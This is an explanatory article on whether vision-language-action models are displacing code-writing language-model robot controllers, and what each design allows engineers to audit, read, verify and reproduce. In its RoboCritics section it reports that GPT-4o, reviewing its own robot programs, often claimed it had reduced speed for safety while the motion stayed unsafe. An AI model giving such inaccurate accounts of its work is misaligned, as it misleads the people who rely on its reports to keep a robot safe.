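# Are Vision-Language-Action Models Displacing Code-as-Policy Robots, and What Happens to Auditability?

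## What are code-as-policy systems and vision-language-action models?

Code-as-policy systems and vision-language-action models are two ways of using a language model to control a robot. In robotics, a policy is whatever maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In a code-as-policy system, the language model writes the policy as a program, which controls the robot by calling ready-made perception and motion functions, known as primitives. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is itself the policy, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly.

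An engineer can read a code-as-policy program before the robot moves, whereas a VLA's policy is held in millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody can read that way. The two designs therefore differ in auditability, which is how well people can establish what a robot will do or why it acted as it did. VLAs have spread quickly since 2023, which raises the question of whether they are displacing code-as-policy systems and making robots harder to audit.

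### The layers of a robot's control software

A robot has to turn a request into electric currents in its motors, and engineers usually divide that job into layers, whose names and number vary. *Robot System Architectures*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, describes a common three-tier arrangement, using a robot that delivers office mail as its example. The top tier chooses the order of deliveries and when to recharge. The middle tier breaks each delivery into steps, such as going to the end of the hallway, opening the door and announcing the package. The bottom tier turns the wheels and steers around obstacles. According to the notes, these divisions often blur in practice.

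RobMoSys' *Separation of Levels and Separation of Concerns* (2017), a guide from a robotics software project, divides the stack into more levels. It classes "grasp blue cup" as a task. A skill translates the task into settings for the software that plans paths and moves the arm. The levels below include individual algorithms, such as the inverse kinematics solver, which calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at a chosen point.

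Four layers of robot control are enough to compare code-as-policy systems with VLAs. Task planning determines which steps to take and in what order. A skill carries out one step, such as grasping a cup. Motion planning finds a path that takes the arm to its target without hitting anything. Motor control moves the joints to follow that path and corrects small errors.

In older robots, a separate piece of software handles each layer. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says these classical parts have explicit interfaces and well-defined responsibilities, and that newer learned systems often blur or collapse the boundaries between them. Engineers call a system "end-to-end" when they train it as one network from sensor input to movement. Code-as-policy keeps most of the old boundaries, while a VLA removes several.

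| Layer | Code-as-policy | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | The generated program | The network, for short instructions |
| Skills | Primitives, plus new functions that the program builds from them | The network |
| Motion planning | Conventional software behind the primitives | The network, one small movement at a time |
| Motor control | Conventional controllers | Usually conventional controllers |

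The table simplifies both designs. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first design its name, places it "at a specific layer in the robot stack," where the program interprets the instruction, processes what the perception functions return, and sets the parameters of the motion functions. But in the paper, a language model also writes a few low-level controllers, including one that balances a pole on a cart. VLAs seldom control the motors directly. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) describes their output as motion commands or action sequences that downstream controllers can execute.

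### One instruction in each design

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put the banana in the bowl. A code-as-policy system gives a language model this instruction, a list of the available primitives and some worked examples. The model replies with a program. If one of the primitives picks up an object and places it on another, the program can be a single line: `put_first_on_second("banana", "bowl")`. When the computer runs that line, an object detector, usually a neural network itself, finds the banana and the bowl in the camera image. A motion routine then moves the gripper to the banana, closes it, carries the banana to the bowl and lets go. Even with a correct program, the robot will put a yellow sponge in the bowl if the detector mistakes it for the banana. The language model writes the whole program before the task starts, and the program stays fixed while it runs. The coding agents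 that came to robotics in 2026 instead write and revise code during the task.

A VLA receives the same instruction together with the current camera image. It outputs a few numbers that encode one small movement: how far to shift the gripper, how far to turn it and how wide to open it. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the network receives the instruction again with the new picture. A simple task may take dozens of these rounds, according to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Nothing in the output marks when the network has located the banana or begun to grasp it, because approach, grasp and release are all encoded as the same kind of numbers. But if someone slides the bowl aside halfway through, the next image shows its new position and the robot can adjust. The one-line program would probably continue to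 the old position unless the primitive checked the bowl's position again.

### From SayCan to RT-2

Both designs came out of Google within about a year. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, April 2022) presented their immediate forerunner, SayCan. Language models could already describe how to clean up a spill, but they had no information about what a particular robot could do. They might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that could not use one. SayCan therefore let the model choose only from a library of skills, such as "pick up the sponge". The team defined 551 skills and trained neural networks to carry them out.

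SayCan chose each step from a library of skills by multiplying two probabilities for each skill. The language model estimated how likely the skill was to be a useful next step for the instruction, and a separately trained function estimated how likely it was to succeed from the robot's current situation. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product and repeated this until the model chose "done". In a practice kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so the robot often failed physically even when its plan was right. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that SayCan cannot support a task that needs a skill missing from the library.

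Liang and colleagues addressed that limit in September 2022. In one of their examples, a robot is told to move a coke can a bit to the right. A planner like SayCan needs an existing skill for that movement. Their language model instead wrote a short program that moves the gripper to the can, closes it, reads its position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and opens the gripper. Nobody had to collect data or train a new skill. The team acknowledged that their system could still do only what the available motion functions allowed, and react only to what the perception functions could describe. *Physical AI* classifies both SayCan and generated programs as skill-based planning, which is reasonable because both depend on skills or functions that already exist.

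Google's next systems did without the library. PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, could interpret images and issue robot commands in English, but according to Lee, a second, smaller model then had to translate each command into movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), published that July, dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to control the robot itself. The paper argued that language models had so far handled only the "higher level" of robot planning, while the lower-level controllers gained nothing from what the models had learned on the web. Google continued training existing vision-language models, with up to 55 billion parameters, on a mixture of web data and robot demonstrations, writing each movement as a string of tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. The demonstrations came from 13 robots that people had steered by hand over 17 months,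 more than 130,000 times by Lee's account.

Brohan and colleagues called the result a vision-language-action model. Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than its much smaller predecessor, RT-1, on instructions from the training data, but it succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could also act on ideas absent from the demonstrations. Lee describes the robot moving a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift when told to. However, it learned no physical skills from the web data beyond those in the demonstrations. The largest version was slow, issuing one to three commands a second. Even so, the method and the name became industry standards, and Lee credits RT-2 with starting a boom in robotics investment that was still going in September 2026.

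### Four meanings of "displacement"

The claim that VLAs are displacing code can refer to research attention, the best measured performance, the robots people use, or the layer of the stack where code is used. The answer may differ for each.

Research attention has shifted the most, at least by keyword count. *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026* (Reuss, 2025) searched submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, for "Vision-Language-Action" and found one for 2024, nine for 2025 and 164 for 2026. Part of that rise must come from the spread of the label, since Brohan and colleagues introduced the term only in July 2023, and Reuss notes that researchers disagree on what counts as a VLA. VLA research has still grown enormously, but Reuss gives no matching count for code-as-policy papers, so research on generated code may have grown too.

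How the two approaches compare depends on the test and the year. In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested their generated programs against CLIPort, an end-to-end network that predates VLAs, on a simulated tabletop. When both the instructions and the objects were new, the programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks and CLIPort completed none. On familiar tasks requiring precise placement, CLIPort scored 97% and the programs 89%. VLAs later changed this comparison, and it changed again in 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models. Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements, which is too slow for most robot work, so benchmark rank may be a poor guide to which design a factory should buy.

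In its yearly census, published in September, the International Federation of Robotics put the world's working stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million (IFR, 2026). Factories installed a little over 600,000 of them in 2025. These headline figures do not separate robots by the kind of software that runs them, but the installation rate limits how fast any new design can take over. Even if every robot installed in 2025 had run a VLA, they would make up only about an eighth of the stock.

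The remaining meaning concerns which layer of the stack contains the code. A VLA can take over skills and motion planning while a program above it still chooses the next step and conventional software below it still limits speed and force. Code can also disappear from a low layer and appear in a higher one. A robot maker could then truthfully say that a network had replaced its code, even though a language model was writing new programs for the same robot.

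### Generated code and hand-written code

Announcements of that kind often concern code that no language model wrote. One example is *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure. Helix 02 has a slow network that interprets language and sets goals, a faster one that turns sensor data into joint targets 200 times a second, and a small one, System 0, that keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure says System 0 replaces 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reported the change under a heading about replacing hand-written code, and noted that Figure had released no error rates and had not said how many attempts its video took. Engineers wrote the replaced code to handle balance and coordination, close to the motors, while code-as-policy programs mostly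 operate several layers higher. Its replacement is therefore evidence that networks are displacing engineers' code, but almost no evidence about code generated by language models.

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish code-as-policy systems from VLAs. They describe a long tradition of engineers writing robot programs by hand, followed by the arrival of VLAs and then a newer attempt to have coding agents write the programs instead. They also compared generated programs with hand-written ones. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs for seven simulated manipulation tasks, and these succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. None of the 12 language models they tested matched that rate when it had to write its program in one attempt. The comparison favours the humans, who could test and debug their programs before scoring,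 and the gap narrowed when the models received feedback on what had gone wrong and could try again.

Generated code can also leave auditors less time for review than hand-written code. An engineer's balance controller may run unchanged on every robot of the same model, so a company can review it once and test it for months before release. A language model writes a new program for each new instruction, and the robot may run it seconds later, before anyone has read it.

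## What can be checked in a program that controls a robot?

A program that a language model writes for a robot is ordinary Python, so an engineer can read it, test it and keep a copy. How much the engineer can learn about the robot this way depends on how the system produces the program and which functions the program calls.

### How Code as Policies writes and runs a program

Liang and colleagues write the whole prompt as code. Python import statements list the available primitives, and each worked example is an instruction written as a comment, followed by the code that carries it out. The system adds the user's new instruction as another comment, and the model writes code beneath it. Earlier instructions and programs can stay in the prompt, so a user can say "undo the last action".

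The model often writes calls to functions that do not exist yet. When it has to find blocks above a certain size, for example, it may call `get_obj_bbox_area`. The system parses the program into a syntax tree, an outline of its structure, and looks for calls to undefined functions. It asks the model to write each missing function, then checks the new code in the same way until every function is defined. For `get_obj_bbox_area`, the model writes code that multiplies the width of the object's bounding box by its height. On 37 robotics programming problems, this method raised the strongest model's pass rate from 81% to 95%. It also makes the code easier to read, because the details are in small functions with descriptive names.

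The system scans the program for import statements, names that begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. If it finds none, it runs the program. The procedure has no step where a person reads the code.

While the program runs, `get_pos("red block")` gets the block's coordinates from the object detector, but `parse_obj("the left most block")` calls the language model, which writes another snippet to work out which block the phrase refers to. So even in this early design, a program that is otherwise complete before the task can depend on code that the model writes while the robot is working.

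*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022), published the same month, had the model write checks into the program. Before the line that grabs a piece of salmon, the program asserts that the robot is close to the salmon. If the assertion fails, the program runs a recovery step that finds the salmon. A reader can see what each action assumes. In tests on ten simulated household tasks, GPT-3 succeeded 34% of the time with these assertions and 28% without them. But a language model judged whether each assertion held, using a text description of the simulated scene. The team left the assertions out on its real robot arm because it could not track the state of the scene reliably enough to check them.

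These systems are now mainly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues could not tell in advance whether a program would work, and their system treated every instruction as feasible. It handled instructions poorly when they were much longer or more complex than its examples, such as building a house from blocks. ProgPrompt got no feedback on whether an action had succeeded, so a program could continue after a missed grasp.

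### A short program, line by line

Suppose a user asks a robot arm to put the blocks that are left of the bowl into the bowl, moving no more than three. A program in the style of Liang and colleagues' examples could look like this:

```python
 1  # put up to three blocks that are left of the bowl into the bowl
 2  names = get_obj_names()
 3  blocks = [n for n in names if "block" in n]
 4  bowl_pos = get_pos("bowl")
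 5  moved = 0
 6  for block in blocks:
 7      pos = get_pos(block)
 8      if pos[0] < bowl_pos[0] and moved < 3:
 9          put_first_on_second(block, "bowl")
10          moved = moved + 1
11  say(f"I moved {moved} blocks.")
```

The first coordinate of a position increases from left to right, so line 8 selects blocks to the left of the bowl. The table shows what a reviewer can check by reading the program and what depends on a neural network that interprets the camera image.

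| Line | What reading settles | What depends on perception |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The program lists the objects once, at the start | Whether the list is complete and the names are right |
| 3 | It keeps only names that contain "block" | Nothing new, but a wrong name from line 2 carries through |
| 4 | It looks up the bowl's position once, before moving anything | Whether the position is right |
| 5, 6 | It starts a count at zero and considers each listed block once | Nothing new |
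| 7 | It looks up each block's position just before deciding | Whether the position is right |
| 8 | It moves a block only if the block's coordinate is smaller and the count is below three | Nothing new, but the coordinates are estimates |
| 9 | It asks for the block to go to the bowl and nowhere else | Whether the robot finds the right block and bowl |
| 10, 11 | It counts attempts and reports them as successes | Nothing |

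A reader can see a fault in the last two lines. If the gripper drops every block, the robot will still announce that it moved three. The reader can also see a possible problem in line 4. If someone slides the bowl to the left during the task, the program will keep selecting blocks by the bowl's old position.

### The five checks

A policy can be auditable in some ways but not in others. Five checks distinguish these ways, and they apply to any policy, whether a program or a neural network.

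1. Reading the policy before it runs: someone other than the system can work out from the policy itself which actions it may command, and under what conditions.
2. Testing it by machine against rules: a tool can determine whether the policy obeys a written rule, either on a set of test cases or for every possible input.
3. Bounding what it can do: someone can name commands that the policy cannot issue, whatever its inputs.
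4. Reproducing a run: someone can give the policy the recorded inputs of an earlier run and obtain the same commands.
5. Locating a fault: after a failure, someone can identify the step at which the first error arose.

The block program is easy to check by reading because its decisions are explicit. It attempts at most three moves and stops after the last block on the list, provided that each primitive returns. Reading can also reveal that a program lacks such a limit. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the robot moves right until the detector reports an apple. A reviewer can see that if the detector never reports one, nothing in that loop will stop the robot.

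The program is also easy to test automatically, without a robot. An engineer can replace `get_pos` with a stand-in that returns chosen coordinates, then check that the program selects the right blocks. A tool can also prove that line 9 runs at most three times, whatever the detector returns.

An engineer bounds the program by limiting the functions it can call. It can use only Python's built-in functions and the primitives it receives, so if no primitive throws objects, no single call can throw one. The scan in Liang and colleagues' system does not check what the program passes to those primitives, so a line that put a full cup on a laptop would pass. Limits on speed and force must be enforced inside the primitives or by a separate safety controller.

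Reproducing a run requires a record of the program and of everything the perception functions returned. The block program issues the same commands whenever those returned values are the same. Asking the language model to write the program again is less reliable. Liang and colleagues set the model to choose the most probable next token at every step, which removes deliberate randomness, but a provider may later change or withdraw the model. With either method, only the commands can be reproduced, not their physical results, so an object that slipped from the gripper the first time may not slip again.

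The same record helps to locate a fault. Suppose the robot fails to move a block that was to the left of the bowl. If the log shows that `get_pos` returned a position to the right of the bowl, the detector made the error. If the coordinates were correct and line 9 ran, the fault lies in the primitive or the gripper. In simulation, Fu and colleagues separate detector errors from other faults directly by running tasks both with real perception and with the simulator's exact object positions. The detector cannot have caused a failure in a run that used exact positions.

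A log of commands alone can be misleading. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 25 simulated manipulation tasks. In some failed tasks, the gripper had gone where the program sent it, but the objects had not ended up where the task required. The team could analyse these failures because it had recorded the observations, the programs, the results of each call and the physical consequences.

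### Proving that a program obeys a rule

Formal verification examines every sequence of events that a mathematical model of the program allows, including rare ones that test cases can miss. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) applies it to programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote for mobile robots. The tool converts a program into an automaton, a diagram of states and the transitions between them. It then combines the automaton with a model of the surroundings in which each perception call may return true or false at any time. A model checker searches the combined diagram for a path that breaks a rule and returns any such path as a counterexample.

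One rule prohibited a wheeled robot from sending a driving command immediately after observing a pedestrian. The language model wrote two programs for turning right at an intersection, and one failed the check. In the counterexample, the robot stops for a pedestrian, a second pedestrian arrives, and the robot drives on without looking again. Another program, for fetching a backpack, could ask a person to hand over the backpack after someone else had already taken it. A tester might not think to stage either situation.

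The model checker tests the program against every possible answer from the pedestrian detector, but it doesn't check whether those answers are right. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the program can obey the rule and still drive into a person. The team also proved that several verified programs remain safe when the robot runs them in sequence, provided that no transition between them breaks a rule. The condition is needed because one program could end just as a pedestrian appears, and the next could begin by driving.

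*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more common problem, that a program may rely on facts the robot does not have. The paper's system, NeSyRo, first has GPT-4o-mini write a specification of the task and a program to carry it out. Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once, then checks the program against the specification. If Z3 finds a violation, the language model uses the details to revise the program.

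NeSyRo then examines the program's skills one at a time, giving each a confidence score:

confidence = *C* × *L*

*L* is 1 if a conventional planning program finds that the skill is possible given the known facts, and 0 if it does not. *C* is a smaller language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how plausible the skill is in the current situation. If the product falls below a threshold, NeSyRo writes a short exploratory program, called a probe, to find the missing information. The probe must pass the same checks before it runs.

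In one trial, the robot had to put a die in a drawer in a dark room. The original program used the middle drawer. A first probe turned on the light, and a second found that the middle drawer was locked, so the language model changed the program to use the top one. A third found trash in the top drawer, and the model added steps to remove it.

NeSyRo was tested on a real arm with four types of task, with some of the facts that the robot needed withheld. Plain Code as Policies succeeded in 10.6% of trials and NeSyRo in 57.5%. NeSyRo also reduced irreversible actions, mistakes that the robot could not undo, from 53 to 7. CodeSift, a method in which a language model reviews the code, reduced them to 29 but left the success rate at 10.6%. NeSyRo still failed often when the task required physical precision. It succeeded in only 20% of trials involving a dark room, mainly because the robot could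 not press the light switch accurately.

Checking the program against its specification contributed little to this improvement. In simulation, the team tested a version of Code as Policies with the solver but without the probes. Averaged over the four task types and three levels of missing information, plain Code as Policies succeeded about 23% of the time, the version with the solver 25%, and the full system 63%. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking skills against the known facts and looking for the missing ones. Part of that benefit depended on a neural network, the language model that scores plausibility. In a separate comparison, removing its score cut success from 62% to 37%, and removing the planner's check cut it to 44%.

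Another weakness of NeSyRo for an auditor is that the same language model writes both the specification and the program. If it misunderstands the instruction, the two can agree and both be wrong. *L* is more independent because it relies on a description of each skill's preconditions and effects, supplied in advance. But someone has to write that description, and NeSyRo cannot validate a skill that it omits.

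Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the system's designer supply the rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduced SafeGate, which bases its checks on two published safety standards, ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), SafeGate rejects unsafe commands before a model generates any code. It then uses a solver to verify conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions for starting an action and conditions for aborting it. The survey also describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether those models had the right meaning remained unresolved. Until that is resolved, a person still has to read the rules, even if software checks the program.

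Another approach is to restrict the language the model writes in. In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025), the model writes programs in a small language of robot skills. A compiler verifies each program and sends errors back to the model until the program passes. This rules out many programming mistakes before the robot moves, but a valid program can still be wrong for the task.

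### What readable code leaves out

A correct program can still act on a wrong detection, as with the banana and the yellow sponge. When Singh and colleagues had a real robot arm sort fruit onto a plate and bottles into a box, one trial failed because the system mistook a soup can for a bottle. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to an instruction to put the bottle in the box.

A general call such as `pick(object)` also hides the motion. Line 9 of the block program does not show the gripper's path, its speed or how hard it squeezes, and it would read the same whether conventional software or a neural network produced the motion. Liang and colleagues used a scripted routine for picking and placing on their real tabletop robot, but they note that `put_first_on_second` could instead be CLIPort, the end-to-end network they also used as a comparison.

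In *RoboCritics*, Kim, White and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a set of safety rules and told it to review and correct its own programs for a small robot arm. The model often wrote that it had reduced the speed to improve safety, but the resulting motion was still unsafe. As an alternative, the team ran each program in simulation and used five checkers to test the motion for collisions, excessive speed, places where a hand could get trapped, fast movement in the direction the gripper's fingers point, and use of too much space. Over three tasks, programs revised with this feedback averaged 7.7 out of 10 on the team's quality scale, compared with 6.3 for programs revised after the model's own review. Neither method reliably removed the places where a hand could get trapped.

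Replacing a general call with more detailed ones lets a reviewer see more of the motion. Fu and colleagues show a single high-level primitive next to the code that Gemini 3 Pro wrote to do the same job with low-level ones. That code includes separate calls for finding an object in an image, which still uses a neural network, and for calculating joint angles. But the reviewer has more to read, and models succeed less often when they have to write the detailed version.

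All of this assumes that somebody reads the program. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people do. In their study, 18 people used a language model to program the arm, and half of them had the motion checkers and a button that prompted the model to fix any problem the checkers found. This group's programs scored about 1.2 points out of 10 higher on the first two tasks, but the difference on the third was not statistically significant. One participant in the study said they accepted the fixes without examining them: "I didn't really analyze it or take it in." Another got the task working first and treated the safety checks as fine-tuning to do later.

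The participants came from a university mailing list and had ten minutes per task, so their habits may not match those of professional engineers. The study also did not measure how often people read the code. But generated programs are supposed to serve people like these, who want to give a robot a new job without learning to program it. Such users may be unable to judge the code even if they read it.

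One remedy is to finish the program well before the robot needs it. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes a controller and a second improves it using automated tests. Once the controller passes, the robot can run it without a language model. Engineers then have a fixed program that they can review once and use repeatedly, as with hand-written code. This approach is less flexible, because the whole process has to be repeated for any request the controller does not cover.

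## What can be checked in a vision-language-action model?

A VLA has no equivalent of line 8 of the block program, where a reader can see which blocks the robot will move and when it will stop. The checks an engineer can do instead depend partly on how the network produces its commands. Some VLAs choose each number in a command from a fixed set of tokens, and others generate a short stretch of movement all at once.

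### Movements as tokens

A language model picks its output from a fixed vocabulary, but a gripper's movements vary continuously. In RT-2, Brohan and colleagues therefore divided the range of each movement value into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, known as an action token. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), RT-2 came in two versions that used different tokens. One wrote the bin numbers as ordinary numerals, while the other reused the 256 least common tokens in its vocabulary to represent the bins.

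*OpenVLA* (2024) used the second method in a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Two image encoders convert the camera picture into numerical features, and a small network converts those features into a form that the language model, Llama 2, accepts. Llama 2 then outputs seven action tokens: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The model does this about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. The team trained it on recorded demonstrations, scoring it only on how well it predicted the tokens for the human operator's movements.

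Suppose that the range for sideways movements runs from −50 mm to +50 mm. The 256 bins divide 100 mm, so each is 0.390625 mm wide. To encode a movement of 20 mm, the software counts how many bin widths it lies above the bottom of the range and rounds down:

bin = (20 − (−50)) / 0.390625 = 179.2, which rounds down to 179

To turn the token back into a movement, the software takes the middle of that bin:

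movement = −50 + 179.5 × 0.390625 = 20.117 mm

The robot moves 0.117 mm too far. For any movement inside the range, the error is at most half a bin, or about 0.2 mm.

Movements outside the range have much larger errors. A 70 mm movement goes into the top bin, number 255, and is decoded as 49.8 mm. OpenVLA sets the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so these errors affect only rare movements. RT-2 used the smallest and largest values instead. If its data had contained stray movements of 500 mm in each direction, its bins would have been 3.9 mm wide, with rounding errors of up to about 2 mm.

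Neighbouring bins represent nearly equal movements, but the tokens borrowed from the end of a vocabulary to label them aren't ordered by similarity. *MolmoAct* (2025) reduced this mismatch by giving neighbouring bins symbols that share characters. The choice of symbols matters little to an auditor, because anyone who knows which movement each bin represents can convert the tokens back into millimetres and degrees.

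The number of tokens becomes a problem when the robot needs many commands a second. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the simplest scheme, which uses one token for every value at every step, so 50 steps of 14 values take 700 tokens. The FAST method uses fewer tokens by representing how each value changes over the whole sequence as a sum of waves, rounding the result, and merging common patterns into single tokens. Because a FAST token doesn't correspond to one value at one step, an auditor has to decode the whole sequence to read any part of it.

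### Movements as chunks

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence that outputs blocks of 50 future commands, called action chunks, without using tokens for movement. It combines a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with a network of 300 million, the "action expert", which generates each chunk by flow matching. This technique, which developers also use to generate images and video, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement.

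To train the network, the team takes a chunk *A* from a human demonstration and draws a chunk of random noise ε of the same size. It then mixes the two, using a number τ between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all movement):

noisy chunk = τ × *A* + (1 − τ) × ε

The network receives the noisy chunk, τ and the observation, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It has to predict *v*, the direction from the noise to the real movement. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many demonstrations and random draws:

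loss = average of ‖ *v* − (*A* − ε) ‖²

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − *A*, which has the wrong sign for their own method of generating movements. That method starts with fresh noise at τ = 0 and repeats one step until τ reaches 1:

next chunk = current chunk + δ × *v*

The calculation takes ten steps, so the step size δ is 0.1. Suppose the noise for one number in the chunk is −1.2 and the demonstrated value is 0.4. The correct direction is 0.4 − (−1.2) = 1.6, so each step adds 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, and ten steps lead from −1.2 to 0.4. On a real robot there is no demonstrated value, so the network estimates the direction again at every step, for all the numbers in the chunk together.

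Flow matching uses a random start because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict one best path might average the two and hit the vase. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left-hand path and others to the right. *ACG* (2025) cites this ability to capture varied demonstrations as a reason for the method's popularity. The random start also means that a robot can move differently when it faces the same scene twice, even if nothing is faulty.

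π0 needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a consumer graphics card: 46 to process the images and instruction, and 27 for the ten steps. Most of the team's robots execute 25 of the 50 commands, which takes half a second, before the network computes a new chunk from new images. During that half second the robot follows its commands without consulting the cameras. If a person reaches in just after the cameras take their pictures, the network cannot respond until the next chunk.

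### Why the model does not write a program for each movement

Google DeepMind also had to design *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) for speed. Large vision-language models often respond too slowly to control a robot and need hardware that it cannot carry, so Google split the VLA in two. A large "backbone" runs in the cloud, where engineers cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. A smaller decoder on the robot's own computer turns the backbone's output into commands and compensates for the delay. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into an action chunk, but each chunk contains several commands, so the robot still receives 50 commands a second.

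At that rate each command lasts 20 milliseconds. A language model that wrote 100 tokens a second would produce two tokens in that time, too few for even the one-line banana program. The delay comes from writing the code. Running it is fast enough, since engineers' balance controllers have long issued commands at higher rates. A code-as-policy system therefore writes a program that covers many movements and leaves the rapid commands to its primitives. In the same report, Google also used this approach with a companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER, which controlled a two-armed robot by writing code. That code called functions that moved a gripper to a chosen position, and the model looked at new images between programs.

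Readable programs written one at a time cannot make the rapid corrections that a VLA makes as cloth slips or a lid sticks, unless the primitives they call already include those corrections.

### The models of late 2026

Newer VLAs often combine both methods. *π*0.6* (2025), a later Physical Intelligence model, generates joint angles and gripper commands at 50 Hz by flow matching, but during training it also learns to predict the same chunks as FAST tokens. *π0.7* (April 2026), which describes the company's newest named model, reports that the model can follow new instructions and recombine skills to perform tasks missing from its training data. The model has a 4-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter action expert, the same sizes as its predecessor. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the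 company attributes the improvement to the training recipe and not the architecture, so an auditor who compared only the two models' designs would miss most of what had changed.

Earlier versions of Google's VLA controlled only a humanoid's upper body. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced one that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingers, including a hand with 22 independent movements. A separate version runs entirely on the robot, for places without a reliable network. Parada did not say whether the main model still splits its work between the cloud and the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the successor on 10 November as Google's most capable VLA.

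A VLA mainly learns which movement to make, whereas a world-action model also predicts how the scene will look as the robot moves (*Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, 2026). Ye, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA built a world-action model called DreamZero from a 14-billion-parameter video generator (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). They argue that VLAs start from models trained on still images, which contain little information about how things move, so a VLA cannot untie a shoelace unless its robot data included that skill.

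DreamZero generates short stretches of future video and the matching commands together, about seven times a second. Ye and colleagues describe this as the product of two probabilities:

P(video and actions) = P(video) × P(actions, given the video)

The predicted video depends on past images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. Once the video is fixed, the actions depend only on the images and the joint positions, so in theory any effect the instruction has on the actions should be visible in the video. An investigator could compare the predicted video with the camera recording. If the predicted video showed the gripper closing on the cup but the real gripper closed beside it, the fault probably arose in turning the prediction into movement. If the gripper also missed in the predicted video, the prediction was wrong.

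This evidence is limited because nothing guarantees that DreamZero's predicted video will always match its actions. Some earlier systems predicted the video first and then computed actions from it, but DreamZero produces both in one network. Ye and colleagues did observe a close match between the two. DreamZero also replaces its predicted frames with real ones after each chunk, so the predictions are lost unless someone saves them. *Action Images* (2026) represents the movements themselves as images from several viewpoints. That could make a command easier for a person to picture, but nobody could review several commands a second while the robot worked.

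### The five checks on a bare VLA

A bare VLA has no planner above it or safety controller below it. In practice, engineers cannot read such a policy before it runs. OpenVLA's weights are published, but no engineer can tell from them whether the robot will stop when the table is empty. Interpretability researchers try to extract this kind of information from a network's internal activity.

An automated tool can test individual cases against rules, for example by feeding the network thousands of recorded images and flagging any command that would move a joint too fast. Proving that no image could ever produce such a command is far harder, because an OpenVLA input image has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). Yang and colleagues' model checker had to consider only two answers from each perception call. Their pedestrian rule could also refer to a named function.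 A VLA has no such function, so a tester needs a separate system to decide when a pedestrian is present.

Action tokens limit what the network can command, but only slightly. In the worked example, no token stands for a sideways movement of more than 49.8 mm. At six movements a second, this limits the commanded sideways speed to about 0.3 metres a second, as long as the software accepts only action tokens. The gripper can still end up anywhere within reach, because the network can repeat the movement. Nothing in the steps of flow matching caps the result, so an engineer has to add a limit afterwards.

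The commands that people most want to exclude are harder to name. A VLA has no throwing function to leave out. A throw is a fast movement during which the gripper opens, and ordinary work requires the robot to move fast and to open its gripper.

A VLA's run can be reproduced, but only from a much fuller record than a program needs. If the model always chooses the most probable token, the same weights, images and instruction should give the same tokens, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Reproducing π0's output also requires the same starting noise. π0 pads every robot's commands to 18 values, so each chunk of 50 commands starts as 50 × 18 = 900 random numbers. A recorder can save these numbers or the seed that generates them. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead builds the starting point from the robot's recent commands, which an ordinary log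 would already contain. The images take up more space. A two-armed robot with three cameras that computes a chunk every half second uses 360 images a minute, and the recorder has to keep them exactly as the network received them.

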